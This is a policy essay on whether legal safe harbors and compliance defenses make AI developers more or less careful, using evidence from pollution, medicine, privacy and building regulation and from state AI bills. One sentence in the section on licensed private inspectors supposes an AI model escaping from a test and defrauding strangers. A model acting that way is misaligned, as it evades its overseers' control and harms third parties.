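Requiring firms to plan can be enough, as a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows. Firms that use large amounts of these chemicals must study how they use them and look for ways to use less, and a state-authorized planner must certify the plan. Firms can keep their plans secret and don't have to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. They had a reason to do so, because buying fewer chemicals saves money. That figure is generous, since it relies on self-reports and a single small project was enough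 to count.

The model does not cover safe harbors, but it is easy to extend to them. Suppose that measure A, the risk process in the two-precaution example, shows the developer that measure B is worth considering. If the developer is liable for all the harm, M is $2 million (the $5 million that B saves minus its $3 million cost), so the developer adopts B. If completing the process earns it immunity, M falls to minus $3 million, and the developer does not adopt B. The legislature would then have to force the developer to act, whereas without the immunity the planning would have been enough.

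Forcing firms to carry out their plans can also discourage them from planning. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, before the cost of planning. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that would benefit the public but cost the firm $2 million, and that the regulator would require the firm to adopt it. Planning is now worth minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to look. If it does look, it has a reason to hide what it finds.

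Illinois's 2026 law could encourage vague frameworks, since a developer can face penalties for breaking its own published framework. The law requires a framework, so a developer can't avoid planning altogether, but a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little and keep the promises general. A developer that commits to delaying a release whenever a test gives an unclear result takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "consider appropriate measures", though it may well be the safer company. Its record of following its framework could also look worse, so a count of how often developers keep their promises would not by itself show which of them are careful.

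### Evidence from pollution and food rules

The best test of planning laws across many firms is *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), by the environmental economist Lori Bennear. It followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing those in the 14 states that adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with those in states that did not. The pounds of toxic chemicals released fell by more at plants under the laws, and those plants were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at its source.

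Bennear's study suggests that paperwork can change behavior. It compares a large number of plants and measures pollution as well as planning. But its data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. Some of the fall that Bennear found might therefore be a change in reporting.

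The gains may also come mostly at the start, since a plant's first review is likely to find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or replacing a solvent. If a company can keep a safe harbor by repeating the same review every year, it could stay protected long after the reviews have stopped improving anything.

The states in Bennear's study added a duty to plan, but plants still had to obey existing pollution limits and got no immunity for planning. The result is good evidence for requiring companies to run a risk process. It is little evidence of what happens when the process replaces another duty, as it would under a safe harbor with full immunity.

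Food safety rules show how much checking a required process can need. Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify the points in production where contamination could happen, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. Each plant chooses its own limits, much as a company using NIST's framework chooses its risk tolerance. But the U.S. Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every plant, who can read the records and take samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate, and also if it ships contaminated food under an adequate plan.

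Even then, the plans were hard to judge. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate them. These inspectors were in the plants all the time and looked at fairly familiar hazards. The Texas attorney general, by contrast, has to wait for a complaint and can then demand a "high-level description" of an AI system. That official could tell that a company had a risk process but would have trouble telling whether it was a good one.

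The department also set limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so that it could test some of the meat as well as read the plans. Testing alone was not enough, because the department could sample only a little of the meat, and some had to ship before the results came back. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, partly because the bacteria might have been on the meat before it reached the plant. An AI developer could similarly object if its model failed a test because of a customer's changes. Still, the department's combination of plans and tests is a useful precedent. A state could require a risk process and require chatbots to pass a few tests on known dangers, such as how they respond to a request for self-harm instructions.

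### How specific a management rule can be

A rule about management can be more specific than NIST's framework. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require chemical plants to analyze what could go wrong and prepare for it. The Environmental Protection Agency's version lists what a plant's written operating procedures must cover, including normal operation, emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards, and requires refresher training for workers at least every three years. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, group this program with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own initiative, because both try to change how firms manage themselves.

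NIST's Manage 2.4, like the chemical rule, covers shutdown. It asks for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that is not behaving as intended. A company could satisfy it with a paragraph in a policy manual. Compliance with the chemical rule is easier to check because an inspector can ask for the shutdown instructions and the date of each worker's last training. A legislature could make Manage 2.4 more like the chemical rule by requiring written steps for shutting down a model, a named person with authority to do so, and a drill every six months.

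This would not dictate how to build a model, so developers would keep most of the flexibility that makes management-based rules attractive. Some other subcategories would be much harder to convert. Nobody can yet say how many hours of adversarial testing are enough for a new model, and a number chosen in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028.

Coglianese and Lazer write that if the criteria for planning are too loose, inspectors can't enforce them consistently, and firms may persuade friendly inspectors to read them generously. They add that if the criteria are too tight, managers can't adapt them to their own operations and the approach loses its main advantage. Loose criteria may do little harm when an agency only wants to prompt companies to think about risk. Loose criteria do more harm when compliance defeats a lawsuit, because an injured person then has to accept whatever risk the company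 decided was tolerable.

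## Whether legal protection reduces care: evidence from medicine, privacy and cybersecurity

New Zealand changed its building code, inspectors and regulator in a single reform, so we can't tell from its leaky homes what a compliance defense does by itself. Other fields offer more direct evidence. Economists have measured how American doctors behave when malpractice law changes, and auditors have checked whether companies in a transatlantic privacy program kept the promises that earned them protection. Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches is the most similar to the AI bills, but nobody seems to have evaluated it.

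A compliance defense could lead more people to follow a framework, and it could separately reduce the harm they cause. The case for safe harbors depends on both effects.

### When the legal standard for doctors changed

An American patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell short of the profession's standard of care. Many states used to define that standard by what local doctors usually did. They switched to a national standard at different times over several decades, which let researchers compare medical practice before and after the switch. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) estimated that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found that local surgery rates also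 moved toward the national rate, most strongly in rural counties.

Doctors therefore changed how they treated patients, not just what they wrote in the records. But Frakes found no change in patients' health. One likely reason is that national custom was no better for patients than local custom, so the switch made care more uniform without improving it.

Frakes and Jena found that limits on damages had little effect on the quality of care, and suggested that this is because the law mostly holds doctors to their profession's own customs. They found signs that doctors respond more when the clinical standard changes. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, by Sharma and McKenna, explains that the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, has since revised its malpractice standard to give more weight to evidence-based guidelines. If those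 guidelines are better than custom, the revision might improve patients' health where limits on damages did not.

These studies show that professionals respond to the law's definition of good care. They don't show what happens when following a document protects someone from a lawsuit, because the doctors remained liable under both standards.

### Guideline defenses in Maine and Oregon

Maine tried such a protection. Under a 1990 law, doctors in four specialties could sign up for an affirmative defense based on guidelines that their colleagues had chosen and the state licensing board had adopted as regulations. More than 400 joined. The 19 guidelines, which took effect in January 1992, were quite specific. One told emergency doctors when a crash victim needed neck X-rays, so they could safely skip the X-rays for a conscious patient with no neck pain or neurological signs. A patient could not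 use a guideline against a doctor unless the doctor had raised it first.

In the eight years Maine's program lasted, no doctor used compliance with its guidelines as a defense in court. The guidelines probably covered no more than 1% or 2% of malpractice cases. Defense lawyers also preferred to show the jury a thoughtful doctor rather than one following a checklist, and they didn't want to be the first to test a new statute. Maine's legislators had hoped to reduce defensive medicine, the unnecessary tests and procedures that doctors order for fear of lawsuits. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) reported that there was too little data to tell whether they had succeeded, partly because the main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems.

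Oregon considered a similar law and first examined what it would have changed. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 as if a safe harbor had applied. Allen (2014), *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reprints their abstract. *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of grant summaries from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the wider totals, and KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, gives the counts of changed outcomes.

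| Claims in the Oregon study | Number |
|---|---|
| Examined | 907 |
| An existing guideline applied | 133 |
| The doctor departed from the guideline | About 65 |
| Following the guideline would have prevented the injury | 41 |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result against the doctor | 14 |

The third figure is inferred from Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, which reports that where doctors had strayed from the guidelines, reviewers thought 63.1% of the injuries were avoidable. The abstract reports a better result for the doctor in 1% of 266 claims, which fits the table if the reviewers examined 266 claims in detail.

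The safe harbor would have helped doctors very little. Mello, Studdert and Kachalia (2017, excerpted in Allen, *Medical Liability*, 2017) explain that no guideline applied in 85% of cases, and that when one did, doctors generally won anyway. They add that state programs of this kind do not appear to have had an impact and have withered. Because the safe harbor would have covered so few doctors, it would have given them little reason to become less careful, as critics feared, and little financial incentive to follow the guidelines.

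Patients had more to gain, since about 5% of the injuries behind the claims would not have happened if every doctor had followed the guidelines. That is the most a safe harbor could have achieved for these patients, and the reviewers knew how each case had turned out when they judged it. It is uncertain whether a safe harbor would have led doctors to follow the guidelines more often. When the Oregon researchers surveyed more than 2,000 health care providers, 82% of respondents agreed that a safe harbor would increase their adherence. But respondents who wanted protection from lawsuits had a reason to agree, and Maine's experience gives no evidence that practice changed.

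Whether the 14 claims would have gone against doctors depends on how a legislature writes the rule. If patients can cite the guidelines too, a safe harbor also makes carelessness easier to prove. Maine's law mostly prevented this. Without a similar rule, an AI developer that publicly adopted NIST's framework but followed it badly could end up worse off.

### Immunity and limits on damages

The US military offers a much stronger test, because active-duty patients treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligent care. Their dependents treated at the same hospitals can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups using the closure of base hospitals, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable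 harm to patients.

This result favors immunity, at least for doctors. In Calfee and Craswell's model, uncertain liability can lead people to take too much care, and doctors who fear lawsuits seem to be an example. Immunity apparently eliminated some unnecessary treatment. But small harms could have gone unmeasured, and military doctors still faced supervision and professional discipline.

Many states have instead capped the damages that malpractice victims can recover for pain and suffering. These caps show what happens when background liability falls, though they differ from a compliance defense because they benefit careless doctors as much as careful ones. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps tend to reduce the number of services without worsening patients' outcomes. They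 also warn that a study reporting no effect may have been too imprecise to detect one, which is an important caveat to their conclusion about outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, supported the research.

Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law* reports that Zabinski and Black used standard indicators of hospital safety to compare five states that adopted caps on malpractice damages with states that did not, before and after the change. AHRQ PSNet's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), which summarizes the published version of the study, reports that preventable adverse events became more common in the states that adopted caps.

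The two findings are compatible. Weaker liability could lead a doctor to order fewer pointless scans and a hospital to spend less on preventing mistakes. The second change might not show up in overall patient outcomes, but it would show up in indicators of preventable injuries. The precautions that AI critics worry about losing, such as extra testing before release, are closer to a hospital's efforts to prevent mistakes than to an unnecessary scan.

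### The US-EU Safe Harbor

European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries that lacked "adequate" privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise called the Safe Harbor, a form of deemed compliance based on self-certification. An American company could certify to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. *Safe Harbor Overview*, a US government page, stated that participating companies "will be deemed adequate" and that member states would waive prior approval of data transfers or grant it automatically.

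World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* recounts that few companies joined in the first year, that their compliance was low, and that a 2001 study found no evidence of significant oversight by the Department of Commerce. A 2002 Commission paper confirmed the study's findings.

The consultancy Galexia then checked every company on the official list in October 2008. For its report, *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Galexia removed duplicates, companies that collected no European data, companies whose certification had lapsed and some other entries. This reduced the list from 1,597 entries to 1,109 current members, of which only 348, or about 31%, met the basic requirements. Some companies had no public privacy policy. Galexia also found 20 non-compliant companies displaying an official-looking seal, and 24 self-certified companies claiming that the Department of Commerce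 or the EU had certified them.

Galexia checked only the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution, so the share of companies that followed all seven principles was probably even lower. But a company could fail the audit because its policy didn't properly explain how to complain, without having misused anyone's data. The audit measured whether companies did what they had promised, and no comparable figures exist for harm to Europeans.

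The Federal Trade Commission later increased enforcement, bringing cases against MySpace, Google and Facebook. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance had improved somewhat but that violations and false claims were still common.

The Safe Harbor program ended over US government access to personal data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook was sending data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The commissioner declined to investigate because the European Commission had already found the Safe Harbor adequate. In *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (October 2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national regulator must be able to examine such a complaint, and it struck down the Commission's decision. The Safe Harbor principles bound companies but not the US government,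 whose national security demands overrode them.

The judgment is therefore poor evidence about whether companies took less care. It does show how deemed compliance can discourage an official from looking further, much as New Zealand's councils had little reason to question a certifier's work. The 1991 Building Act protected builders who had relied on a document before the regulator withdrew it, but the Court of Justice gave companies no transition period, and thousands had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

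### Privacy seals on websites

A website can also buy a seal to show customers that it respects their privacy, and the best-known issuer in the 2000s was TRUSTe, a private organization. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. His earlier summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites. The difference also held among complex commercial sites, so it did not arise simply because the seal attracted online shops.

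Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning the people who most want a certificate are often those who deserve it least. A seal brings customers to a dubious shop but does little for an honest, well-known one. Edelman (2006) adds that certifiers were paid for each certificate they issued and earned nothing by rejecting an applicant.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. If so, the seal might have improved the sites that bought it, even though they remained worse than average. Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites can't show how the certified sites would have behaved without the seal. Edelman also judged the sites by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that had Edelman on its advisory board and whose criteria for an untrustworthy site were broader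 than TRUSTe's privacy rules.

The rival BBBOnline seal seems to have done better, but fewer sites carried it. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?* reports 600 to 700 sites, compared with more than 2,400 for TRUSTe's seal, and suggests that BBBOnline's labor-intensive review may be the reason.

Neither seal gave its holder any legal protection, so these results concern who adopts a voluntary standard, not how liability affects care. The same selection could occur with a safe harbor, because the companies most likely to be sued have the most to gain from one.

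### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect on November 2, 2018. It gives a business an affirmative defense to certain data breach lawsuits if its cybersecurity program meets a recognized industry standard, such as NIST's (Jones Day, 2018). Burgess (2018) contrasts this incentive with the penalties in privacy laws that California and Colorado had recently passed. Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the Texas law later took a similar approach.

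According to ClassActionU (2025), a business that uses the defense must prove that its program met the law's requirements. It adds that the defense covers claims such as negligence but not breach of contract, and that the business must still notify people whose data it has lost. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns that a business may struggle to prove compliance because some of the standards, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. Some of the federal security rules that the law also accepts are flexible. The rule for health data, for example, may require a hospital to consider a measure but not to adopt it.

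Utah and Connecticut passed their own versions in 2021, followed by Iowa in 2023 and Texas in 2025. The Connecticut and Texas laws protect businesses only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover what they lost.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws led businesses to adopt a framework, or whether breaches became less common or less damaging. Law firms have written a lot about how to qualify for the Ohio defense, which is evidence of some interest but not of adoption. Eight years is long enough for an effect to appear, so the lack of an evaluation weakens the case for copying the law.

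Ohio's law would be difficult to evaluate. Nobody keeps a list of the businesses that conform, because they don't have to register or obtain a certificate. Many hold the data of people in several states and could face lawsuits elsewhere, which weakens the incentive to adopt a framework just for Ohio. Breach notices are an imperfect measure of harm, since a business with a better program may detect and report breaches that another would miss. A researcher could start by checking court records to see how often defendants raised the defense and what happened in those cases.

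### What carries over to AI developers

The small effect that Kachalia and colleagues predicted for Oregon's safe harbor depends on medical guidelines being narrow. A guideline on neck X-rays is irrelevant to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. NIST's AI framework applies to almost any AI system, so a defense based on it could come up in most lawsuits against a developer. It could therefore reduce liability much more than the Oregon safe harbor would have, so the finding that such rules change little for doctors isn't reassuring about AI. The framework would also give developers less guidance than medical guidelines give doctors, because it rarely specifies what to do. The doctors Frakes studied moved toward practices they could observe in other doctors. Developers following NIST's framework might converge on similar paperwork while testing their models very differently.

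Doctors are also more exposed to lawsuits. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite survey data showing that 31% of American physicians have been sued for malpractice. People this exposed may well be overcautious, so some protection could remove waste. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a release faces competitive pressure not to, and has no equivalent of a medical license to lose. The military study is therefore weak evidence that immunity would be harmless for AI developers.

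The US-EU Safe Harbor is a closer match for proposals that would protect a developer as soon as it signed a commitment or published a protocol, as in SB 3444 or OpenAI's 2025 letter to California. Many companies joined, but most of the members that Galexia checked had not met its basic terms. An affirmative defense like Ohio's guards against this better, because the defendant has to prove its compliance in court while the other side's lawyers look for gaps. But this scrutiny comes only after someone has been hurt and has sued, and many cases settle before a judge examines the evidence.

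Edelman's result suggests caution in judging any AI safe harbor that becomes law. If the riskiest developers are the most eager to qualify, they could have more incidents than other companies even if the framework made them safer. If careful companies qualify because they already do the work, the safe harbor could look effective without having changed anything. To measure the effect, a state would need incident records from before the law took effect, both for companies that later qualified and for companies that did not. Texas could at least publish how often companies raise its AI defense and whether they found the violation through an internal review, their own testing or a complaint.

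## Safe harbors that depend on outside inspection, and the record of building inspectors

Neither the US-EU Safe Harbor nor Ohio's data breach law required an outside inspection before protecting a company. Some people who accept that safe harbors can breed carelessness would keep them anyway, provided that someone outside the company inspects the work first. A careful legislature could set four conditions:

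1. An independent inspector confirms that the company has done the required work.
2. The protection expires, and the company has to pass again to renew it.
3. The protection covers state penalties but not claims by people the company has injured.
4. The company loses the protection if it knew of a danger and neither reported nor fixed it.

Inspection makes it harder to qualify with paperwork alone, and expiry stops a company from relying for years on one good review of a system that has since changed. If victims can still sue, the company still has a reason to take precautions that aren't on the inspector's checklist. The last condition would deny protection to a company like DaimlerChrysler, which followed industry standards but knew that its minivan seats were dangerous. None of the proposals below meets all four conditions.

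### Requiring both precautions

In the two-measure example, immunity for the documented risk process (measure A) led a developer facing strong background liability to skip measure B, which was extra testing and a delayed release. An inspector with access to the test records and staff might be able to tell whether the developer had also done B, so immunity could be made to depend on an inspector confirming both measures.

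Qualifying costs the developer $5 million. Doing nothing costs it $10 million multiplied by its background liability, so it qualifies only if that liability exceeds 50%. The table gives the chance of harm under each rule.

| Background liability | No safe harbor | Immunity for A alone | Immunity for A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% to 50% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
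| 50% to 60% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 60% to 67% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Above 67% | 2% | 7% | 2% |

On these figures, the strict safe harbor never makes the system more dangerous, and it makes it much safer between 50% and 67%. But developers between 20% and 50%, who would have adopted measure A in return for immunity, do nothing under the strict version. A stricter condition therefore attracts fewer firms where liability is weak, which is where the case for safe harbors is strongest.

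Above 67%, the developer would have taken both measures anyway. The strict safe harbor adds no safety there, and it takes away the victims' claims when something still goes wrong, which is a good reason to protect the developer only from penalties.

Such protection is worth having only if the penalties are large. For example, if a developer's background liability is 25% because only one victim in four would win, doing nothing costs it $2.5 million, while taking both measures costs $5.5 million, including what it would still expect to pay victims. A fine on every developer without a certificate would have to exceed $3 million to change its decision. If the state could fine it only after a disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening, the fine would have to exceed $30 million. The 2026 Illinois law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. A developer whose background liability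 is 25% because it has only $25 million has little reason to fear a fine on top of a judgment it already can't pay.

The table is also based on an inspector who makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the inspector always notices a missing risk process but notices missing tests only half the time. Without a safe harbor, a developer with a background liability of 70% would take both measures. With one, it can pay $5 million for both and be sure of immunity, or pay $2 million for measure A alone. If the inspector then notices the missing tests, the developer expects to pay another $4.9 million in damages, so the second option costs $4.45 million on average. The developer therefore skips the tests, and the chance of harm rises from 2% to 7%. On these figures, the inspector would have to notice more than about 61% of missing tests to prevent this.

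### Licensed private inspectors

Dean Ball has proposed one of the most detailed safe harbors of this kind, which would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse if a private body certified them. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each would write safety standards and audit its members once a year. A developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private body expelled it for breaking the standards.

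Developers may choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a negligent body, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax inspector, since it could lose its own immunity after a rival's disaster. But a commission might hesitate to use this power, because it would punish careful developers along with the careless one. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

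The protection would leave a developer liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Ball argues that claims over customers' misuse are different because the victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. If that comparison is right, it justifies the protection whether or not anyone inspects the developer. The comparison may not hold, though, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help a fraudster, if imperfectly, which a phone company can't easily do with its lines. Ball also offers a weaker version that gives full protection for harms below some limit, such as $500 million, and only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above it.

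California's SB 813 began as a similar bargain. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, explains that the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Anyone sued for an injury or property damage caused by a certified model would have had an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer.

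The bill therefore failed the condition about known dangers. The analysis warned that companies would have a reason not to examine certified systems at all, and it predicted that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The attorney general could not have modified a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill.

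The committee replaced the defense with a presumption of due care, which an injured person could rebut with admissible evidence. The bill stalled in May 2025. That October, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The Senate revived the bill in January 2026, and the governor signed it on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

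The final law offers no safe harbor. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor's examination of a system to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm the system caused. That is the weakest of the five grades of protection, and close to how courts already treat industry standards. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". It must also write procedures for suspending organizations that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent their findings or fall short of the standards. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

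SB 813 also became less demanding about results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a July version in which a state commission would have written an "advanced safety standard" for systems with demonstrably good outcomes. The final law drops the commission and has working groups help identify standards.

Developers don't have to hire these auditors. The 2025 analysis suggested that certification might attract companies even without a legal reward, because customers and government buyers would trust a certified system. That is plausible, but TRUSTe's privacy seal offered a similar benefit, and Edelman found that sites carrying it were less trustworthy than sites without it.

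### Proposals in other states and Congress

Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would keep legal protection as the reward for verification. The attorney general would license verifiers for specific risks, and each applicant would have to propose measurable targets for reducing them. A company sued over a verified system would get a presumption against liability, but only for injuries from the risks the verifier had checked. For example, verifying a chatbot for child safety would not protect its developer against a claim that the chatbot had helped a thief.

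To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary lawsuit, that the company had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that this had caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring a correction the verifier had ordered. It leaves out ordinary carelessness, so the presumption would give a merely careless developer something close to immunity.

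HB 628 largely meets the condition about known dangers. A company that found a new danger would have to tell its verifier or risk losing the presumption. A company that never looked for dangers would have nothing to report, but the verifier's plan must require it to keep monitoring, which partly addresses this problem.

The attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's license if a system it had passed caused a material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent, though the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. This would give verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but they could also lose their licenses without having made a mistake. In the two-measure example, a system with both precautions still has a 2% chance of causing harm. If a verifier had 50 such clients with independent risks, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one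 system would cause harm, even if the verifier did its job perfectly. Good verifiers might stay out of the business, or verify only systems that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

HB 628 was still in a House committee at the end of May 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly. Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April and that Connecticut's legislature then passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verification organizations and set up an advisory council.

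In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft under which a federal center would license verifiers and receive their results, and large developers would have to hire a verifier twice a year. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom has promoted this model since before SB 813. It takes no corporate donations, but it once hoped to be a certifier, so it is not a neutral judge of the model.

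Fathom's main design principle, set out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, is that one organization should build the system, another should test it and a third should set the standard. New Zealand's building regime already separated these roles among builders, certifiers and the Building Industry Authority.

### Who checked New Zealand's walls

The private certifiers of the 1991 Act are a close precedent for licensed AI verifiers. They had to carry approved insurance and could not have a financial interest in the buildings they checked, but section 56 did not count the client's fee as one. A developer who disliked a strict certifier could therefore hire a more relaxed one for the next project, or go to the council. California's SB 813 similarly lets an auditor accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, so long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

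The evidence doesn't single out private certifiers as the cause of the leaks. The people Hunn and colleagues interviewed in 2002 made similar complaints about certifiers and councils, and they liked having a choice between them. Council inspectors also had reasons to be lenient. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly, and some interviewees thought local politicians were so eager to attract developers that standards suffered. Hunn and colleagues admitted that much of this evidence was anecdotal, but they found it consistent.

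The law also did not require anyone to look at the wall before deciding that it met the code. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence that officials inspected walls just before the cladding went on, the last chance to see the flashings and the building wrap. Several people said that inspection fees were too low to pay for inspections at that stage. Some councils even wanted trusted, experienced contractors to inspect their own work.

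Officials relied on documents instead. Councils and certifiers often accepted private appraisals of cladding products at face value, although an appraisal of a panel could not show whether a builder had joined it properly to a window. Hunn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect every council to have the skills to judge every new method, but they considered relying on appraisals and producer statements unsatisfactory.

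Councils increasingly demanded producer statements, which are written assurances that work met certain specifications, to limit their own liability. A council that feared a lawsuit could have sent an inspector to look at the flashings, but it was cheaper to ask the builder or designer to vouch for the work. Liability led these councils to collect evidence that would help them in court but not necessarily reveal leaks. An AI auditor who feared being sued might similarly ask a developer's executives to sign a statement that the tests were thorough.

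Officials were also unsure what each certifier could approve. A certifier might check the parts of a design within its approved scope, leave the rest to the council and then inspect the whole building. Hunn and colleagues reported a lot of confusion over whether certifiers could approve cladding that did not follow the acceptable solution, and warned that dividing the work between certifier and council could cause failures. Ohio's plan to license verifiers for some risks and not others would create similar boundaries.

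A safe harbor that depends on inspection needs inspectors who catch other people's mistakes, and these councils and certifiers passed thousands of walls that leaked. Hunn and colleagues did not consider their performance a fundamental cause of the leaks, and thought the critics were blaming inspectors for the industry's failure. This is reasonable if the question is who built the bad walls, rather than whether inspectors could be relied on to catch them.

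The insurance requirement did not keep the system working either. Insurers grew unwilling to cover certifiers for leaks as the scale of the problem became clear, and Parliament then ended the certifiers' role in 2004. Insurers could have improved inspection in the 1990s by charging careless certifiers more, but they seem to have reacted mainly after the buildings were up and the losses had appeared. Professional liability policies also usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the mistake happened. An owner who discovered rot after the certifier had lost its cover might therefore have had nobody to collect from.

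### Guidance and certificates at Grenfell Tower

England's building rules resembled New Zealand's but gave official guidance less legal weight. The regulations required a building's outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and a government document, Approved Document B, explained how to achieve that. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder who had followed the guidance could use that fact as evidence in its favor, but the evidence was not conclusive.

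In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the construction industry had treated the government's guidance on the building regulations as if it settled whether a wall was lawful. The inquiry recommended that the guidance include a clear warning that following it would not necessarily satisfy the regulations.

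This complicates the case for weaker safe harbors. If designers and inspectors treat mere evidence of compliance as proof, a statute's wording may not make them look beyond the document. A busy company could treat California's "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the same way. The wording still matters in court, where a victim can argue that the guidance was inadequate, and a company that takes legal advice will know that.

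The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were when folded into the box shape used on the tower. The British Board of Agrément, a private body that manufacturers pay to certify construction products, issued a certificate that was misleading about how the panels behaved in a fire. The inquiry criticized the Board for being too willing to accommodate its customers and for failing to manage the conflict between attracting business and investigating products rigorously.

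The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the private inspectors who could check building work in place of a council had a similar conflict, because they had to win and keep the clients they were supposed to police. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do the job. But the local council's building control department had checked the work at Grenfell, and the inquiry found that its surveyor was overworked and inadequately trained. As in New Zealand, taking away the client's fee would have removed one reason for leniency, but it would not have provided the time and expertise needed for a proper check.

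### How Illinois will audit AI developers

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a broader move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. Passing the audit gives a developer no immunity, but the audit is compulsory, so the law avoids the problem of too few firms taking part.

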